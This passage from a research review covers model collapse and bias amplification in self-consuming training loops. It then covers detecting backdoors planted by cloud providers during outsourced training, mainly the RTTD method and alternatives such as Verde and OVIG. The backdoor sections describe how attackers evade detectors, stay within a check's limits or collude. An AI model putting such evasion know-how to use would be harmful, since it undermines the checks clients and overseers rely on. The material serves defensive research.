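Whether collapse is a practical danger depends on similar assumptions. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them. The invented 30% minority shows why the difference is so large, assuming that each model still reproduces nine-tenths of the share it sees and each generation contributes the same amount of data.

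| What each model learns from | Minority share after 5 generations | After 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| The original data and all earlier outputs | 23.7% | 19.4% |
| Half fresh real data, half the previous model's output | 24.6% | 24.5% |

Accumulating data keeps the share from disappearing quickly, but it still falls slowly because the original data become a shrinking part of the total. A steady supply of fresh real data stops the fall at 24.5%, a loss of 5.5 points. Taori and Hashimoto's formula would allow a loss of up to 6 points for a label with the same starting share and a δ of 3 points.

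Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that long-term robustness may require fresh real data in every round. In an early test on language models, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it (*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, 2023).

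Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, which they distinguish from convergence on a few outputs and from the amplification of earlier models' flaws. A model whose error stays bounded can still be permanently damaged. Under any definition, average error is a poor guide to Wyllie's question, since it can stay low while a small group fares much worse.

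### Tests on language models

Wyllie's generators were variational autoencoders, a simple kind of image model, and were far smaller than current commercial systems. Later studies have looked for similar effects in language models, mostly small ones.

One study used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and American political news. Holistic AI, the company behind the study, reports in its summary *Bias Amplification* that the model leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own text. Accumulating data did not stop this, even when the researchers had collapse under control. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced collapse and growing bias to different sets of neurons. If that holds for larger models, a remedy for collapse may not correct bias.

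In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) credit the 2024 paper with showing that feedback can destroy fairness, but write that its analysis "does not extend to the data ecosystem of LLMs". Their experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and steadily reduced the share of one group's data, to imitate users who give up on a model that serves them badly. In one test, a model continued news articles from an evenly balanced set. The share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71% over three generations of synthetic data, but only to 60% with real data and the same shrinking group. Accumulating data across generations slowed the rise.

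Another of their measures, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics questions, narrowed instead, apparently because the models were getting worse at mathematics overall. Wyllie's classifiers similarly closed a fairness gap by giving everyone the same answer. To reduce bias, Wang, Cai and colleagues used a method similar to STAR. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the better ones, with extra selections for the disadvantaged group.

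Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, argue that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on short biographies, had it complete new ones from their opening words, and retrained it on the results, for five rounds. They then measured how unequally it recognised the occupations of men and women in real biographies. Their index of inequality rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved from 42%. By the fourth round the index had reached 20.4, but MMLU had dropped to 34% (guessing scores 25%). Inequality therefore rose ahead of the loss of knowledge only in the first round, after which both worsened together. The evidence for their claim is clearer in a variant that restarted from an earlier model each time, where the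 index rose immediately to 17.5 and MMLU was still at 39% after five rounds.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also cite the 2024 paper. The combination of loops that Wyllie and colleagues described is now a subject in its own right. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a generator whose outputs change what people like. People then choose which outputs to keep, and the generator retrains on those. Wyllie's simulation used a rule instead of people, resampling the real data to match the last classifier's predictions.

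## Detecting tampering in outsourced training: the paper of 2025

Wyllie's fourth paper with Papernot's group is about deliberate tampering by a company hired to train a model, whereas the bias in the 2024 simulations grew without any tampering. Hengrui Jia led the paper, and Wyllie was second of five authors.

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose a defence for a client who has data and a training procedure but lacks the hardware to run it. The client rents servers from several cloud providers, some of which may plant a backdoor, and gets back only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To detect tampering, the client repeats parts of the training on other providers' servers and checks whether the results match. In the main experiments, this method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly,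 but it needs about six honest servers, and checking a large share of the training is expensive.

### Why backdoors are hard to find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that is added to a model during training and set off by a particular input, called the trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* gives the example of a traffic-sign model that mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Such a model can work normally on every other sign, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

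A cloud provider controls the whole training process. It can use different data, change the algorithm or train for longer, and the client sees none of this. Many defences are designed for attackers who can only alter the training data, which the defender can then inspect.

The client could inspect the finished model instead. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, reconstructs a plausible trigger for each of the model's possible answers and flags the model if one of these triggers is abnormal. Jia and colleagues found that it missed half of the backdoored models when the server had trained the backdoor gently enough. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in language models were also much harder to detect when the attacker trained them more aggressively or more conservatively than usual.

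These detectors look for known signs of a backdoor, which an attacker can learn to avoid. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Jia and colleagues measure what honest training produces and treat any clear departure from it as suspect, so they don't need to know what the backdoor looks like.

### How the comparison works

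The method, called RTTD, has five steps:

1. The client chooses a primary server to do the whole training in stretches of k steps. A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. The client downloads the weights after each stretch.
2. For m of these stretches, the client also sends the starting weights and the instructions to the other n − 1 servers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of the n returned models behaves.
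4. The client finds the group of distances that vary least, and takes these to be the distances between honest models.
5. The client tests whether the primary server's distances fit that group. If they do, training continues from its weights. If not, the client can discard them and continue from a model that does fit.

Honest servers also return slightly different weights, because they shuffle the data differently and their hardware rounds numbers differently. These differences can build up with every step, so shorter stretches of training make tampering easier to detect but require more uploads and downloads.

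RTTD normally measures distance with Zest, a technique that Jia, Papernot and others published in 2022. Zest hides parts of some reference images and records how a model's answers change. It uses these changes to summarize which parts of each image matter for which answer, then compares the summaries of two models. Comparing the weights directly would take less computation, but an attacker could fool that comparison by keeping the changes to the weights small, because two models with almost the same weights can behave differently.

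Here is an invented example with four servers, in which server 1 is the primary and has tampered with the training.

| Distance between models | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Server 2 | – | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Server 3 | – | – | 0.021 |

Suppose the client assumes that three of the four servers are honest. Three honest servers have three distances between them, so the client sorts all six distances and finds the three consecutive values that vary least, which are 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022. An honest primary server would have two distances like these, one to each of the other honest servers. The two smallest distances for server 1 are 0.27 and 0.31, so the client rejects its update. Server 2 passes with 0.020 and 0.022, even though it is far from server 1.

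RTTD makes this judgement with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. RTTD rejects a server when the p-value is below 0.01.

Four servers, three of them honest, are too few for this test, because it then compares three distances with two and even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.2. The lowest possible p-value is 0.024 with four honest servers and 0.002 with five. In practice, Jia and colleagues needed about six honest servers for accuracy above 95%. For smaller groups they tried a simpler outlier test, which made no errors with five or more servers, but they call its cut-off arbitrary and don't claim it would work elsewhere.

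### Results with honest and malicious servers

The main experiments used image classifiers, including one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and one for GTSRB (traffic signs). In each of 15 runs, eight servers were honest and eight each planted a different backdoor. The repeated stretch usually came halfway through training and lasted about five passes through the data.

| Servers | Judged honest | Judged malicious |
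|---|---|---|
| 120 honest | 119 | 1 |
| 120 malicious | 0 | 120 |

RTTD therefore caught every malicious server and had a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious servers RTTD identified, but that figure is its accuracy over all 240 servers. Jia and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the one error. They identified this threshold after seeing the results, so new runs would have to confirm it.

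The method also worked on a larger image dataset, ImageNet, and on a language model that sorted news articles by topic. In the language test, it correctly judged all five servers, two of which were malicious.

It was much less accurate at the very start of training, at only 74.0%. The weights are random at that point, so even honest servers can move them in quite different directions. The main text reports just one error among 32 models from early in training, so the problem looks smaller there than in the appendix. Jia and colleagues argue that later training tends to erase a backdoor planted this early, and they confirmed this on CIFAR-10. A learning rate ten times higher, which makes each update larger, also made honest and malicious servers harder to tell apart. This is easier to avoid because the client sets the learning rate.

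A pass applies only to the stretch of training that the client repeated. When the starting model already contained a backdoor, RTTD did not flag honest servers for continuing from it. That is fair to the servers, but the client learns nothing about tampering in earlier stretches.

### Attackers who know the defence

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew that the client would use Zest. They tried to make a backdoored model behave like a clean one on partly hidden images. The backdoored model came closer to the clean one, but never as close as two clean models are to each other. Knowing exactly which reference images the client would use helped the attackers very little.

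RTTD did worse in a later test on a language model. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and seven servers, one of them malicious. They picked 100 predictions on which the model was nearly undecided between two words, and had the attacker try to tip each one towards the second choice. The attacker succeeded in 86% of cases with no check, 64% when it had to stay within RTTD's limits, and 0% under OVIG, the team's own method.

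This is a real weakness, but the test went beyond what Jia and colleagues had designed their method to handle. Zest works only for classification, and they had written that models which generate text or images would need another measure of distance. Su and colleagues made their own adaptation and compared the evidence each method relies on, without reproducing the full systems. Their attacker also changed individual predictions rather than installing a trigger. The results for image classifiers still hold, but a client training a language model should not rely on RTTD in this form.

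### Honest servers, collusion and cost

The honest servers can be a minority. Six honest servers out of 22 were enough for an accuracy above 95%, because malicious servers with different backdoors differ from one another as well as from the honest ones. The paper concludes more broadly that the method works with three or more servers if at least one is honest, but the experiments do not support that. A single honest server has no other honest server to match, and even with two the client has to change the procedure.

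Under the proposed change, the client sends each of three providers the same job five times. If one provider is malicious, the client gets ten honest models and five with the same backdoor, as if five servers had colluded. Colluders can return exact copies, which are closer to each other than honest models are. But the client looks for a group of 45 distances, the number between ten honest models, and five copies have only 10 between them. The 50 distances between copies and honest models are enough to form such a group, so the method depends on these varying more than the honest distances, as they did in the experiment. Jia and colleagues expect many errors once there are as many colluders as honest servers.

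Finding enough independent providers may be difficult. Each provider also receives the client's training data, which could rule the method out for medical or financial records.

The repetition adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps, where n is the number of servers. Checking a given share of the training therefore requires that share times n − 1 extra full training runs. With 16 servers, checking 10% of the training adds the equivalent of 1.5 full runs, and checking all of it adds 15. With seven servers, the figures are 0.6 and 6.

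The paper's cost example divides training into 45 stretches. A client who repeats five of them on 16 servers pays for about 1.7 extra training runs. If the client chooses the five at random and the primary server tampers with one stretch, the client has an 11% chance of repeating it. If the server tampers with ten, the client has a 73% chance of catching at least one, assuming the comparison never fails.

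The value of a partial check depends on whether an attacker has to tamper repeatedly. Jia and colleagues think this is likely, because further training weakens a backdoor and the primary server doesn't know when the training will end. But the server might guess that the end is near when accuracy stops improving. The client could guard against this by always repeating the final stretches of training.

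A cheaper option is to test the providers on a small job first and hire only those that pass. This works only if a provider that was honest in the test stays honest afterwards.

### Other ways to verify a training run

A cryptographic proof of training, like the one for decision trees in the 2023 paper, would remove the need for other honest providers, but it is still far too slow for neural networks. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. They cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 125 million parameters.

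Verde also repeats the training with several providers, but it needs only one of them to be honest, even if all the others collude. It does this by removing the numerical variation that RTTD has to tolerate. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Verde's software fixes the order, so honest providers get identical results. If two results differ, a referee finds the first step at which the providers disagreed, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The client can be the referee, since this takes little computing power.

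The fixed order made training a model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower. Two providers would therefore use about 3.2 times the computation of one ordinary run, before any dispute. RTTD would use seven times the computation of an ordinary run to check every step with seven servers. For a client who wants the whole run checked, Verde uses less computation and relies on weaker assumptions, if the providers agree to use its software.

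Other methods reduce repeated work. In *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor repeats every step but updates only the model's last layers, which makes the check three times as fast as the training step. In experiments on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the method could detect an attack at the step where it began. However, the auditor needs hardware that can run the model, which the client in Wyllie's paper may not have.

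OVIG has a committee replay randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the gradients, the calculated direction in which each weight should change. It allows for the differences that honest runs on different hardware produce. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of Qwen3-4B, checking 5% of the training with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computation. Most of the committee must be honest. A 5% check would miss most tampering in a single place, so the provider also pays a deposit, about $490 in their example, and loses it if caught. The deposit has to outweigh what the provider could gain by cheating. That gain is easier to estimate when a provider skips work to save money than when it plants a backdoor.

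*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the trainer's own machine produce the evidence. A program records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at each update, and replays about 1% of the updates to check them. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%. A single false update has a 99% chance of avoiding replay, but the chance that 500 of them all do so is only about 0.7%. No second provider has to repeat the work, which removes RTTD's largest overhead. However, the practical version assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot alter or imitate the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own computer.
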